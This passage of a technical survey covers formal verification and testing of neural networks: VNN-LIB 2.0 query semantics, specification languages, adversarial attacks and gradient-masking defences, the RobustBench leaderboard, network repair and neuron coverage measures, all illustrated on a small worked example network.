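- **Expressiveness.** A query can refer to only one network, with one input tensor and one output tensor. A property that compares two networks, or two runs of the same network, does not fit.
- **Types.** A user cannot state which kind of numbers the verifier should reason about. Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, while many verifiers treat them as functions of real numbers.
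- **Semantics.** Nothing defines which mathematical problem a query stands for. Without such a definition, nobody can prove that a verifier, or a tool that generates queries, is correct.

Version 1.0 has no official grammar, which still causes confusion about what it could express. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, whereas Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0.

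SMT-LIB does not have these faults, but its task is easier because its queries contain the whole problem. A VNN-LIB query refers to a model in a separate file. This lets people verify the same file they deploy, but the query has no exact meaning unless the model file has one.

### The network theory

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. To keep VNN-LIB independent of changes in ONNX, Roy and colleagues define it in terms of an interface, which they call a network theory. A model format has to supply:

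- its number types, and the set of numbers that each type represents
- its representation of tensors and models, with rules for checking their types and shapes
- a way to refer to the output of any node, and a test for whether two models have the same structure
- the function that a model computes at each node, and the meaning of operations such as + and ≤

Any format that supplies these can be used with VNN-LIB, and Roy and colleagues mention PyTorch's as a possibility. If ONNX gains a new number type, only the network theory for ONNX has to change. The verifier reads the operator set version from the model file, so a complete record of a verification result has to include both that version and the VNN-LIB version. Roy and colleagues remark that people sometimes leave this information out.

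The network theory separates the semantics of VNN-LIB from that of ONNX, but doesn't define the semantics of ONNX. A complete network theory gives every query an exact meaning. ONNX still has no formal semantics, so a query about an actual ONNX file is only as precise as the documentation of ONNX's operators.

### The query for the example network

A VNN-LIB 2.0 file begins with a line that gives the version of the language. The rest of the query for the example network at ε = 0.4 is:

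```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] -0.4))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.4))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -0.4))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.4))
(assert (> Y[0,1] Y[0,0]))
```

The first line declares a network f, which the user connects to an ONNX file when starting the verifier. The next two lines declare the input X and the output Y, with their number type and shape. These names don't have to match the names in the ONNX file, since the verifier matches inputs and outputs by their order. So if a new export of a model swapped two inputs of the same shape and type, the type check would not detect the swap.

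The first four assertions describe the perturbation set by requiring X[0,0] and X[0,1] to lie between −0.4 and 0.4. Indices start at 0, so these are x1 and x2. The last assertion requires class 1 to have a higher score than class 0, which makes the margin negative.

The query describes the violation because a verifier looks for values that satisfy all the assertions at once. Under the semantics of VNN-LIB 2.0, a query is a claim that something exists:

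there is an X with −0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.4, −0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4 and y1 > y0, where (y0, y1) = f(X)

The property is that y0 ≥ y1 for every input in the square. It fails exactly when some input in the square has y1 > y0, so the query is the negation of the property. Here the query is unsatisfiable, so the property holds. With 0.51 in place of 0.4, the input (0.51, 0) would satisfy all five assertions.

Mistakes are easy to make with this convention. Someone who writes the desired condition, y0 ≥ y1, in the last line gets a satisfiable query, and the verifier may return the correctly classified input (0, 0) as a "counterexample". Swapping the signs in the first two assertions is worse because the mistake is less visible. It requires x1 to be at least 0.4 and at most −0.4, which no input satisfies, so the query is unsatisfiable for every network and the user may conclude that a network is robust when it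 is not.

The choice between > and >= in the last line determines whether a tie counts as a violation. It makes no difference at ε = 0.4, but at ε = 0.5 the scores tie at (0.5, 0), so the query is satisfiable with >= but not with >. Agate, one of the verifiers in the 2026 competition, could not yet read strict inequalities, so its users would have had to use >=, which counts ties as violations.

Queries for real images are much longer. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it needs 1,568 bounds. With ten classes, the last assertion has to combine nine comparisons with "or", because any of the nine wrong classes could score higher than the correct one.

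### Hidden layers and several networks

Version 2.0 also allows constraints on values inside the network. For the example network, a user could add this line between the declarations of X and Y:

```
(declare-hidden H real [1,2] "hidden")
```

H now refers to the outputs of the two hidden units. If the user replaces the four bounds on X with assertions that H[0,0] and H[0,1] equal 0, the query checks whether any input that leaves both units inactive gets class 1. Geng and colleagues use this kind of activation pattern as a specification. The query is unsatisfiable because y1 is 0 when both units are inactive. The string "hidden" has to match a name in the ONNX file, unlike X and Y, so renaming that tensor would break the query.

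Properties that compare two runs need two declarations. The score y1 of the example network never falls when x1 rises, and a query for this property is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1,2])
  (declare-output V real [1,2]))

(assert (<= X[0,0] U[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] U[0,1]))
(assert (> Y[0,1] V[0,1]))
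```

The query is satisfiable if there are two inputs with the same x2 where the input with the smaller or equal x1 has the higher score y1. No such pair exists. If the user swaps the roles of x1 and x2, the query becomes satisfiable, for example with X = (0, −1) and U = (0, 0), because y1 is not monotone in x2.

The line "equal-to f" requires g to be the same model file as f, not just a different file that computes the same function. "Isomorphic-to" is for two networks with the same graph but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Both declarations allow the verifier to reuse results it has computed for one network, such as bounds on its hidden units, when it analyses the other. According to Roy and colleagues, this makes verification drastically more efficient. Merging the two networks into one file, as version 1.0 required, hides the relationship between them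 from the verifier.

Isomorphic networks may use different number types, which is useful for quantisation, the conversion of a network to lower-precision numbers. However, VNN-LIB 2.0 does not convert between types, and both sides of a comparison must have the same type. If the original network outputs float32 and the quantised copy outputs float16, a query cannot directly compare their outputs.

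### Permission to ignore rounding

Declaring every variable as "real", as in the queries above, avoids this restriction. It also explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function of real numbers, even though the deployed network will round its results. If the variables were declared as "float32", the query would be about the rounded computation. A query may not mix "real" with other types.

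Many existing verifiers ignore rounding, so Roy and colleagues thought that declaring such verifiers incompatible with the standard would be as undesirable as leaving the problem unmentioned. Instead, they replace the network theory with one whose only number type is "real" and keep the rest of the definition the same. This doesn't make any proof more reliable, but a reader can now see from the query which kind of arithmetic the result is about.

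They also wrote out the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant (a program that checks definitions and proofs). This ensures that the syntax, typing rules and semantics fit together, and other people can build on it to prove a verifier or a translation tool correct. The Agda version doesn't prove anything about a particular network or verifier, and it can't show that a user's query expresses what the user meant.

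### When the requirement becomes part of the network

The limits of version 1.0 forced some benchmark authors to move part of the requirement into the network. LinearizeNN is about a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The requirement is that the controller's output stays close to a linear approximation:

A·x + b + U_lb ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + U_ub

where U_lb and U_ub are the permitted errors. The bounds on the output depend on the input, and the authors of the benchmark could not write this in VNN-LIB 1.0. They added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer that computes the required combination. The query then only has to compare outputs with constants.

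The benchmark ml4acopf required a larger addition. Its network predicts how to run a power grid at the lowest cost for a given demand, and the requirement is that the prediction doesn't violate the physical and technical constraints by more than a tolerance. For instance, the power arriving at each point of the grid has to match the power leaving it. Calculating the violations takes sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so the benchmark includes the calculation in the network as a second component. A verifier therefore has to handle trigonometric functions as well as the matrix multiplications and ReLUs that make up the predicting part.

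In both cases the verified file differs from the one someone would deploy. If the added layers contain an error, the proof is about the wrong requirement. Version 2.0 removes the need for the added layers in LinearizeNN, because an assertion can now contain a formula over inputs and outputs. It does not help with ml4acopf, because version 2.0 supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

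A third benchmark, NN4Sys, includes a learned database index in which the output of a first network determines which second network to use. Verifiers did not support this selection step, so NN4Sys uses a single larger network trained to replace the whole structure, and a property proved for the replacement may not hold for the original.

Scaling is a more common source of differences. One of the ACAS Xu properties requires that the score of "clear of conflict" be at most 1500 if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. But the network works with scaled values. Multiplying its output by 373.95 and adding 7.52 gives the score in the requirement, so a query about the stored network uses a limit of about 3.99 instead of 1500. Someone who knows the aircraft but not the scaling cannot check that number.

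CAISAR, a platform for specifying and verifying machine learning models, can add the scaling to the network automatically, so that the requirement keeps its original units. However, the verifier PyRAT proved only two of the ten ACAS Xu properties when the scaling was part of the network, compared with six when the properties themselves were scaled. It ran out of time on the other four of those six.

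The competition has begun to move to the new format. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a version in VNN-LIB 2.0, and four further benchmarks existed only in that format. Two of these four are variants of ACAS Xu, one named after monotonicity and the other after isomorphic networks. If a verifier could not read something in the 2.0 version, it could use the 1.0 version where one existed. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 next year.

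### Three languages for writing requirements

Vehicle, CAISAR and DNNP let people write a requirement in the form in which it should hold, and leave it to a program to produce the query. DNNP is the language of the DNNV framework and works inside Python. Without its import lines, local robustness of the example network at ε = 0.4 would look like this:

```
N = Network("N")
x = np.array([[0.0, 0.0]])
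e = 0.4

Forall(
    x_,
    Implies(
        (x - e) <= x_ <= (x + e),
        argmax(N(x_)) == argmax(N(x)),
    ),
)
```

CAISAR uses WhyML, the language of the Why3 platform. Following the pattern of its published examples, the requirement is:

```
goal robustness:
  let nn = Model.read_model "example.onnx" in
  let eps = (0.4:t) in
  forall x. Vector.has_length x 2 →
    (forall i. 0 ≤ i < Vector.length x →
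      .- eps .≤ x[i] .≤ eps) →
    let y = nn @@ x in
    y[0] .≥ y[1]
```

Here @@ applies the network to an input, and the dots mark operations on non-integer numbers.

The DNNP version requires only local robustness, while the CAISAR version specifies the correct class and so requires classification robustness. Either language can express either requirement, but the published examples differ in the same way. The DNNP example for Fashion-MNIST compares two of the network's answers, while the CAISAR example takes the correct label from a dataset.

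Because DNNP is embedded in Python, a user can load and scale the data with the same code that prepared it for training. In the Fashion-MNIST example, the user states ε in terms of the original pixels, and the program divides it by 0.353, the standard deviation used to scale the data, so an ε of 0.1 becomes about 0.283 for the network. WhyML is strongly typed, which prevents type errors in the specification. A single CAISAR goal can cover every sample in a dataset.

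Vehicle's *Specification language* also has quantifiers, tensors, networks and datasets, so the requirement would again be a statement about all inputs in the square. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* explains that a program should write the queries because they are very low-level, often extremely large, and hard to read. Many verifiers also don't accept "or", so a single property may turn into many queries. The example network needs one query because it has only one wrong class, but a digit classifier with ten classes could need nine for each image, and all nine would have to be unsatisfiable.

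DNNV and CAISAR often produce these queries by changing the network, as the benchmark authors did by hand. Suppose a verifier can only handle robustness, and the requirement is that whenever an image is classified as a coat, "pullover" scores at least as high as "sneaker". DNNV adds layers that sort the outputs into violations and non-violations, then has the verifier check the extended network for robustness. Shriver and colleagues report that such translations raised the share of existing benchmarks that verifiers could support from 30% to 74%. Automatic translation is less error-prone than editing each network by hand, but the user also has to trust the translator. DNNV reduces the risk of false counterexamples by running the network on them.

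A verifier may also be unable to decide a requirement that can be written down. *The CAISAR Platform* includes a requirement on two networks in sequence and another that two networks give nearly the same output. One verifier reported a violation of the first requirement, and two ran out of time after an hour. All of them ran out of time on the second.

### Networks in proof assistants

Verifiers search for a proof automatically. In a proof assistant, people can instead define the network mathematically and prove theorems about it, including theorems that hold for a whole class of networks. *TorchLean* (2026) describes earlier work by Brucker and Stell (2023), who built tools to import trained networks into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and prove safety or correctness properties there.

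*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites several projects that use Rocq (formerly Coq). Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023) formalised piecewise affine activation functions, which consist of linear pieces with constant offsets. ReLU is one of them. A network built from such functions is itself piecewise affine, so a proof can treat each piece with linear arithmetic. Bagnall and Stewart verified generalisation guarantees, which limit a model's error on new data from the same distribution. Such a guarantee allows some errors, so it doesn't rule out an adversarial example near a given input.

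*TorchLean* brings networks into the proof assistant Lean and uses one definition of the graph for the specification, the running network and the verification. It does this because many failures in deep learning software come from ordinary mismatches between the three, such as wrong tensor shapes or differences in how programs prepare the data. Its tests include robustness, controller safety, and problems in the style of VNN-COMP with ONNX and VNN-LIB files. The proofs do not cover the fast numerical routines that carry out the computation, so a theorem about the graph applies to the running program only if those routines compute what the graph specifies.

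## Searching for adversarial examples as a test

Given a query, many verifiers search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, because the search takes less computation. Each search is a test with the same parts as a test of ordinary software. The seed is an input with a known label, such as a test image. The perturbation set contains the altered inputs to try. The expected output is the seed's label, and the test fails if the search finds an input in the set that the network puts in another class. If ε is too large, the seed's label is wrong for some inputs in the set, and the test can fail on an input that the network classified correctly.

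The search is a minimisation problem:

minimise margin(x) over all x with ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ ε

where x̂ is the seed. If the lowest margin is negative, the input that has it is a counterexample. Attack programs usually maximise a loss L instead. This can be the margin with its sign reversed, or the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability that softmax gives to the correct class.

### Following the gradient

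The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each input number increases. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to compute it. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses it for a single step:

x′ = x̂ + ε · sign(∇L(x̂))

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into 1, −1 or 0, so every input number with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

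For a linear model, no other change within ε increases the loss more. If the model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, the step changes the score by ε·m·n. The maximum norm of the change is still only ε, so changes too small to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the score across 784 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The same step made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

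A deep network is only roughly linear, so the gradient at the seed can be misleading a distance ε away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the one-step method is meant to be fast and does not look for the best adversarial example. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give its update for the maximum norm in this form:

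x_{k+1} = Proj(x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k)))

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves any input that has left the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. If the set is a square, Proj clips each number to its permitted range. PGD usually starts from a random point in the set, and a restart repeats the search from a new one.

### The example network at ε = 0.51

At the seed (0, 0), both hidden units of the example network receive 0, where ReLU has a corner and no derivative. Software must therefore assign a value to the derivative, usually 0. The gradient is then (0, 0), so the one-step method stays at the seed, where the margin is 1, and finds no counterexample. If the software used 1 instead, the same method would move to (0.51, 0), which is a counterexample.

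A random start avoids the corner. The two diagonals cut the square into four triangles of equal area, and in each of them the margin is a different linear function:

| Triangle | Margin | Gradient of the margin | Where PGD ends | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 − 2·x1 | (−2, 0) | The edge x1 = 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Top | 1 − x1 − x2 | (−1, −1) | (0.51, 0.51) | −0.02 |
| Bottom | 1 − x1 + x2 | (−1, 1) | (0.51, −0.51) | −0.02 |
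| Left | 1 | (0, 0) | Its starting point | 1 |

PGD moves against this gradient to lower the margin. With a step size of 0.1, a search that starts at (0.1, 0.3) in the top triangle goes through (0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.5). The next step would take x2 to 0.6, so the projection returns it to 0.51. The search continues along the upper edge to (0.4, 0.51), where the margin is 0.09. At (0.5, 0.51) the margin is −0.01 and the class has changed, and the last step reaches the corner.

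In the left triangle, where x1 is below −|x2|, both units are inactive and the margin is flat, so a gradient search that starts there cannot move, whatever its step size or number of steps, and needs a new start. One start in four lands in this triangle, so k restarts all fail with probability (1/4)^k, which is about one in a thousand for five restarts and one in a million for ten. Following the gradient is still far better than drawing points at random, which would find a counterexample about once in a hundred draws.

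Anyone can verify (0.51, 0.51) by running the network once and checking that the input lies in the square and gets class 1. This check doesn't depend on how the search worked or whether its code had bugs. If a network has random components, its answer may differ from run to run, so one run is not enough. In some of their experiments on such networks, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

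A failed search does not prove that the property holds. At ε = 0.5 every restart fails because the property holds, but at ε = 0.51 every restart can fail by bad luck even though the property is false, and the two results look the same. The probability (1/4)^k doesn't help in practice, because calculating it requires knowing how much of the square is flat. For a real network, nobody knows what share of the starting points leads to a counterexample, and the share may be zero.

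### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Researchers usually run the test on every image in a test set and report the robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no counterexample. A better attack can only lower this number, so the number is an upper bound on the true share. A proof gives a lower bound. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked an MNIST network that its developers had proved robust at ε = 0.3 on 93.32% of the test images. The robust accuracy under their attacks was 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 images are undecided. The developers had trained this network specifically to be easy to verify.

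Croce and Hein trace many overestimates of robustness to two weaknesses of standard PGD. The first is its fixed step size, which the user has to guess. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of steps.

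PGD's other weakness is the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying both scores of the example network by 1,000 doesn't change any answer, but the margin at (0.2, 0.1) grows from 0.6 to 600. Softmax then gives class 1 a probability of about e^−600, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 0, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes 0 as well. PGD stops moving, although the network is as fragile as before. Croce and Hein found this problem in a defence published by Atzmon and colleagues. The defence's accuracy was 79.67% against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% against their full set of attacks. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to give PGD useful gradients again.

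Their alternative loss is the difference of logits ratio (logits are the scores before softmax):

DLR = −margin / (highest score − third-highest score)

Rescaling the scores multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. The loss needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on the example network.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

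- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the class
- Square Attack, a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses only the network's scores

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using several attacks matters because different attacks fail on different networks. Against one defence by Pang and colleagues, Auto-PGD left an accuracy of 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss. Attacks can also succeed on different images for the same network, so together they may leave a lower accuracy than the strongest one does alone. Square Attack needs no gradient, so flat regions like the left triangle do not trap it in the same way.

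Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining network, robust accuracy was 0.03 points higher than reported. Its developers had tested it with a variant of PGD using 180 restarts.

### Defences that hid the gradient

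A failed kind of defence that Goodfellow and Papernot call gradient masking explains most of the large drops. In their example, a classifier reports only its most likely class and no probabilities. A tiny change to the input then usually leaves the output unchanged, so an attacker has no gradient to follow, but the classifier still gets wrong every image it got wrong before. The attacker can train a substitute network to imitate the classifier's answers, find adversarial examples for the substitute, and use them on the original, where they often work too.

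Athalye and colleagues investigated how common gradient masking was. They examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed without proof to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. They broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. Accuracy fell to 9% or less for the six and to 55% for the seventh.

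Some of these defences process the input in a way that has no useful derivative. Suppose a designer rounds both inputs of the example network to the nearest multiple of 0.2. The output is then constant within small patches, so the gradient is 0 almost everywhere and PGD doesn't move from its starting point. Athalye and colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation for such cases. It applies the rounding when computing the output but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. From (0.23, 0.04), which rounds to (0.2, 0), the attack gets the gradient (−2, 0) and moves right. When it reaches (0.51, 0.04), the network rounds the input to (0.6, 0) and the margin is −0.2.

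Other defences add randomness, so a gradient from one run is unreliable for the next. Attackers can get around this by averaging the gradient over several runs. One defence randomly rescaled and padded each image, and its developers claimed that attacking many random choices at once was computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

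- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network's internals work better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on the change still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε does not make attacks more successful.

The rounded example network shows the fourth sign, since PGD is stuck even though about one random point in a hundred is a counterexample. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs may not cover every case, but researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises this habit, because some defences hide their gradients without showing the signs.

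By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against that particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues examined whether these attacks tested the defences well enough. They chose thirteen defences from the leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all thirteen, so they didn't select the results afterwards. They circumvented every defence, and in most cases reduced the network's accuracy to that of a network without the defence. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. In several of those papers, the attack had maximised a loss that was a bad measure of success, so even a perfect search for the maximum could have missed existing adversarial examples.

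Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Croce and Hein wanted a protocol that needs no adjustment for each new defence, but they present AutoAttack as a minimum test that every new defence should face, not as the strongest possible attack. Results for one defence support both positions. This defence keeps only the k largest activations in each layer, so the output jumps unpredictably when the input changes. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50% with no tuning, and more restarts of Square Attack together with Auto-PGD then reduced it to 7.40%. On a different network with the same defence, the adaptive attack of Tramèr and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%.

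### The leaderboard and its errors

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard, and invited other researchers to submit stronger adaptive attacks. The best-known ranking is for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved next to the AutoAttack result:

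| Network | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, ranked first | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| A network by Peng and colleagues with MeanSparse added | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse is an operator that developers insert into a network after training. If AutoAttack alone had decided the ranking, MeanSparse would have raised the record for robust accuracy by more than 1.5 points. But under a stronger attack, it slightly lowered robust accuracy.

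The leading network dates from 2024, and its training data included 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. Without an attack, it classifies 93.68% of the test images correctly, close to the 94.78% of an ordinary network whose robust accuracy is 0%. For about 20% of the test images, it gives the right answer but has a known adversarial example. Only one network in the ranking has a proven robust accuracy, which is 32.24%, compared with 32.64% under attack. For all the others, the leaderboard gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

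Changing the attacks or the test images can make robustness scores incomparable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out the FAB attack and tests on a quarter of the images, which makes its scores about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. The paper discloses this and tests competing methods the same way, so its own comparisons are fair, but comparing its scores with the leaderboard's would make its method look better than it is.

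*Auto-ART* (2026) offers an automatic check for gradient masking, which detected 11 of 12 known cases. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from 64% to 100%. The paper's reference table labels networks ranked below tenth on the RobustBench leaderboard as "top-10" entries. It also lists a robust accuracy of 64.58% for one of them, whose clean accuracy is 87.33%. RobustBench lists 60.73% for that network and 64.58% for a larger one.

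*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a more basic objection. It found that even simple detectors recognise almost all of AutoAttack's images at 8/255, so an attacker would rarely succeed with them. This is a reasonable criticism of the benchmark as a model of real attacks, but it doesn't affect the formal property, which covers every input in the perturbation set whether or not a detector would flag it. A detector would also become part of the system under attack, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented several defences that relied on detection.

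### Repairing a network from failing tests

Programmers fix the bug that a failing test reveals. The closest equivalent for a network is adversarial training, which adds the counterexamples to the training data with their seeds' labels. In the version by Madry and colleagues, training looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)

PGD approximates the inner maximum for each training image, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss at the input it found. Both steps are repeated throughout training because updating the weights may make earlier counterexamples harmless. Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence but could not show that it was less robust than its developers had claimed.

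Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried the idea with the one-step method. The error rate of their MNIST network on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same size barely helped, giving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. The benefit therefore came from choosing inputs on which the network fails, not just from having more inputs.

A network trained on adversarial examples may learn to resist the attack used in training and little else. According to Goodfellow and Papernot, networks trained on one-step examples usually resist new one-step examples, but iterative attacks usually fool them. One of the ICLR 2018 defences combined adversarial training with a special encoding of the pixels, and was 80% accurate against the attack it was trained on. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 30%, below the 47% of Madry and colleagues'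 network, which didn't use the encoding.

Adversarial training that uses little compute can also fail abruptly as ε grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), FreeAT, a fast training method, reaches a robust accuracy of 40.23% at ε = 8/255 but 0% at 16/255, where training with ten PGD steps reaches 22.29%. Fitting to a weak attack would explain this drop, but the accuracies alone don't establish the cause.

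A repair of the example network at ε = 0.51 can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the failing test is (0.51, 0), and retraining reduces the weight of h1 in the score y1 from 1 to 0.9. The margin at (0.51, 0) rises from −0.02 to 0.031, so the test now passes. But at (0.51, −0.51), h1 is 0, so changing its weight leaves the margin at −0.02. Raising the bias of y0 from 1 to 1.03 would have repaired the whole square, because y1 never exceeds 1.02 there, but rerunning the old test can't distinguish this repair from the first one.

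*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by ending the process with a proof. The program turns the specification into a function that is negative exactly where an input violates it. For local robustness in the example network, this function is the margin. A global optimiser that needs no gradient searches for the function's minimum. The program then retrains the network with a penalty for each counterexample, and doubles the penalty if the violation persists. When the search finds no more counterexamples, the verifier ERAN tries to prove the property. If ERAN finds a counterexample that the search missed, the repair continues.

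They tested SpecRepair on 36 repair tasks for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. It produced a provably safe network in 28 of them, ran out of time in six, and in two the verifier was inconclusive. The repaired networks gave the same advice as the originals on a median of 99.5% of sampled inputs, although one agreed on only 14.5%. A competing program, nRepair, succeeded in 29 tasks and was much faster, but its median agreement was 87.6%. DL2, which trains with logical constraints but doesn't check the result with a verifier, produced a safe network in only three tasks.

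On images, SpecRepair repaired all 100 MNIST cases and 88 of 100 CIFAR-10 cases at ε = 0.03. The median accuracy of the MNIST network fell from 97.8% to 96.0%. Each case concerned the perturbation set of a single image. When Bauer-Marquart and colleagues grouped the MNIST images, SpecRepair repaired all ten groups of 10 and three of the four groups of 25. The final proof covers only the images in the group, so the repaired network may still have adversarial examples close to other images.

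## When testing can stop: coverage measures and statistical bounds

A tester who has found no counterexample has to decide when to stop searching. For ordinary software, programmers often use code coverage, the share of a program's statements that at least one test has executed. Code coverage is little help with a neural network, because almost every input runs the same instructions. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input reached 100% code coverage in most of the systems they tested.

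### Counting activated units

Pei and colleagues proposed counting the network's units instead:

neuron coverage = units that at least one test activates / all units

Neuron coverage is the share of units that at least one test activates. A test activates a unit if the unit's output is above a threshold, for instance 0. (The paper's formula counts only units that every test activates, but its definition in words and its algorithm use "at least one".) The random inputs that reached 100% code coverage had a neuron coverage below 10%.

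In the example network, the one passing test (0.2, 0.1) activates both hidden units (h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 0.1), so neuron coverage is already 100%. A tester who stopped there would miss the counterexample (0.51, 0) at ε = 0.51, which activates the same two units. The class depends on the size of h1 + h2, but neuron coverage only records whether each unit was above 0.

A higher threshold makes full coverage harder to reach, but there is no obvious right value. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues scaled each layer's outputs to the range 0 to 1 and measured eight networks' coverage on their ordinary test images. Average coverage was 85.6% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75.

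Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) introduced finer measures in *DeepGauge*. Most of these compare a unit's output with its range on the training data. The table applies the measures to the example network, assuming that the outputs of both hidden units ranged from 0 to 1 in training.

| Measure | Share of ... that some test reaches | After the test (0.2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage, k = 4 | equal sections of each unit's training range | 2 of 8 |
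| Neuron boundary coverage | regions above and below each unit's training range | 0 of 4 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | regions above each unit's training range | 0 of 2 |
| Top-k neuron coverage, k = 1 | units that had the highest output in their layer | 1 of 2 |

The tests (0.2, ±0.1), (0.3, ±0.3) and (0.4, ±0.4) raise both k-multisection and top-k coverage to 100%. All six pass, but they miss (0.51, 0) because each measure is calculated one unit at a time. Boundary coverage would be more useful here, because any input that pushes a hidden unit above 1 also gets class 1. A tester who looked for such inputs within the square would find a counterexample near a corner. But boundary coverage can never exceed 50% in this network, since a ReLU unit cannot output a negative number.

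### Generating tests that raise coverage

DeepXplore needs several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an unlabelled input that all of them put in the same class c, picks one network j at random, and changes the input to increase

Σ over k ≠ j of Fk(x)[c] − λ1 · Fj(x)[c] + λ2 · n(x)

where Fk(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and n(x) is the output of a unit that no test has activated yet. The first two terms make network j disagree with the others, and the last term raises coverage. The program follows the gradient, as an attack does, but only makes changes that the user allows, such as darkening the whole image or covering part of it with a black rectangle. In one case, a driving network that had correctly steered left steered right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

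Comparing networks saves the work of labelling, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share. The example network and the smaller replacement that computes y1 = ReLU(2·x1) both give class 1 at (0.51, 0), so a test that compares them there passes.

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks with a program designed to raise neuron coverage. The inputs it generated had 34.4% higher coverage on average than the same number of random inputs, and 33.2% higher than adversarial examples.

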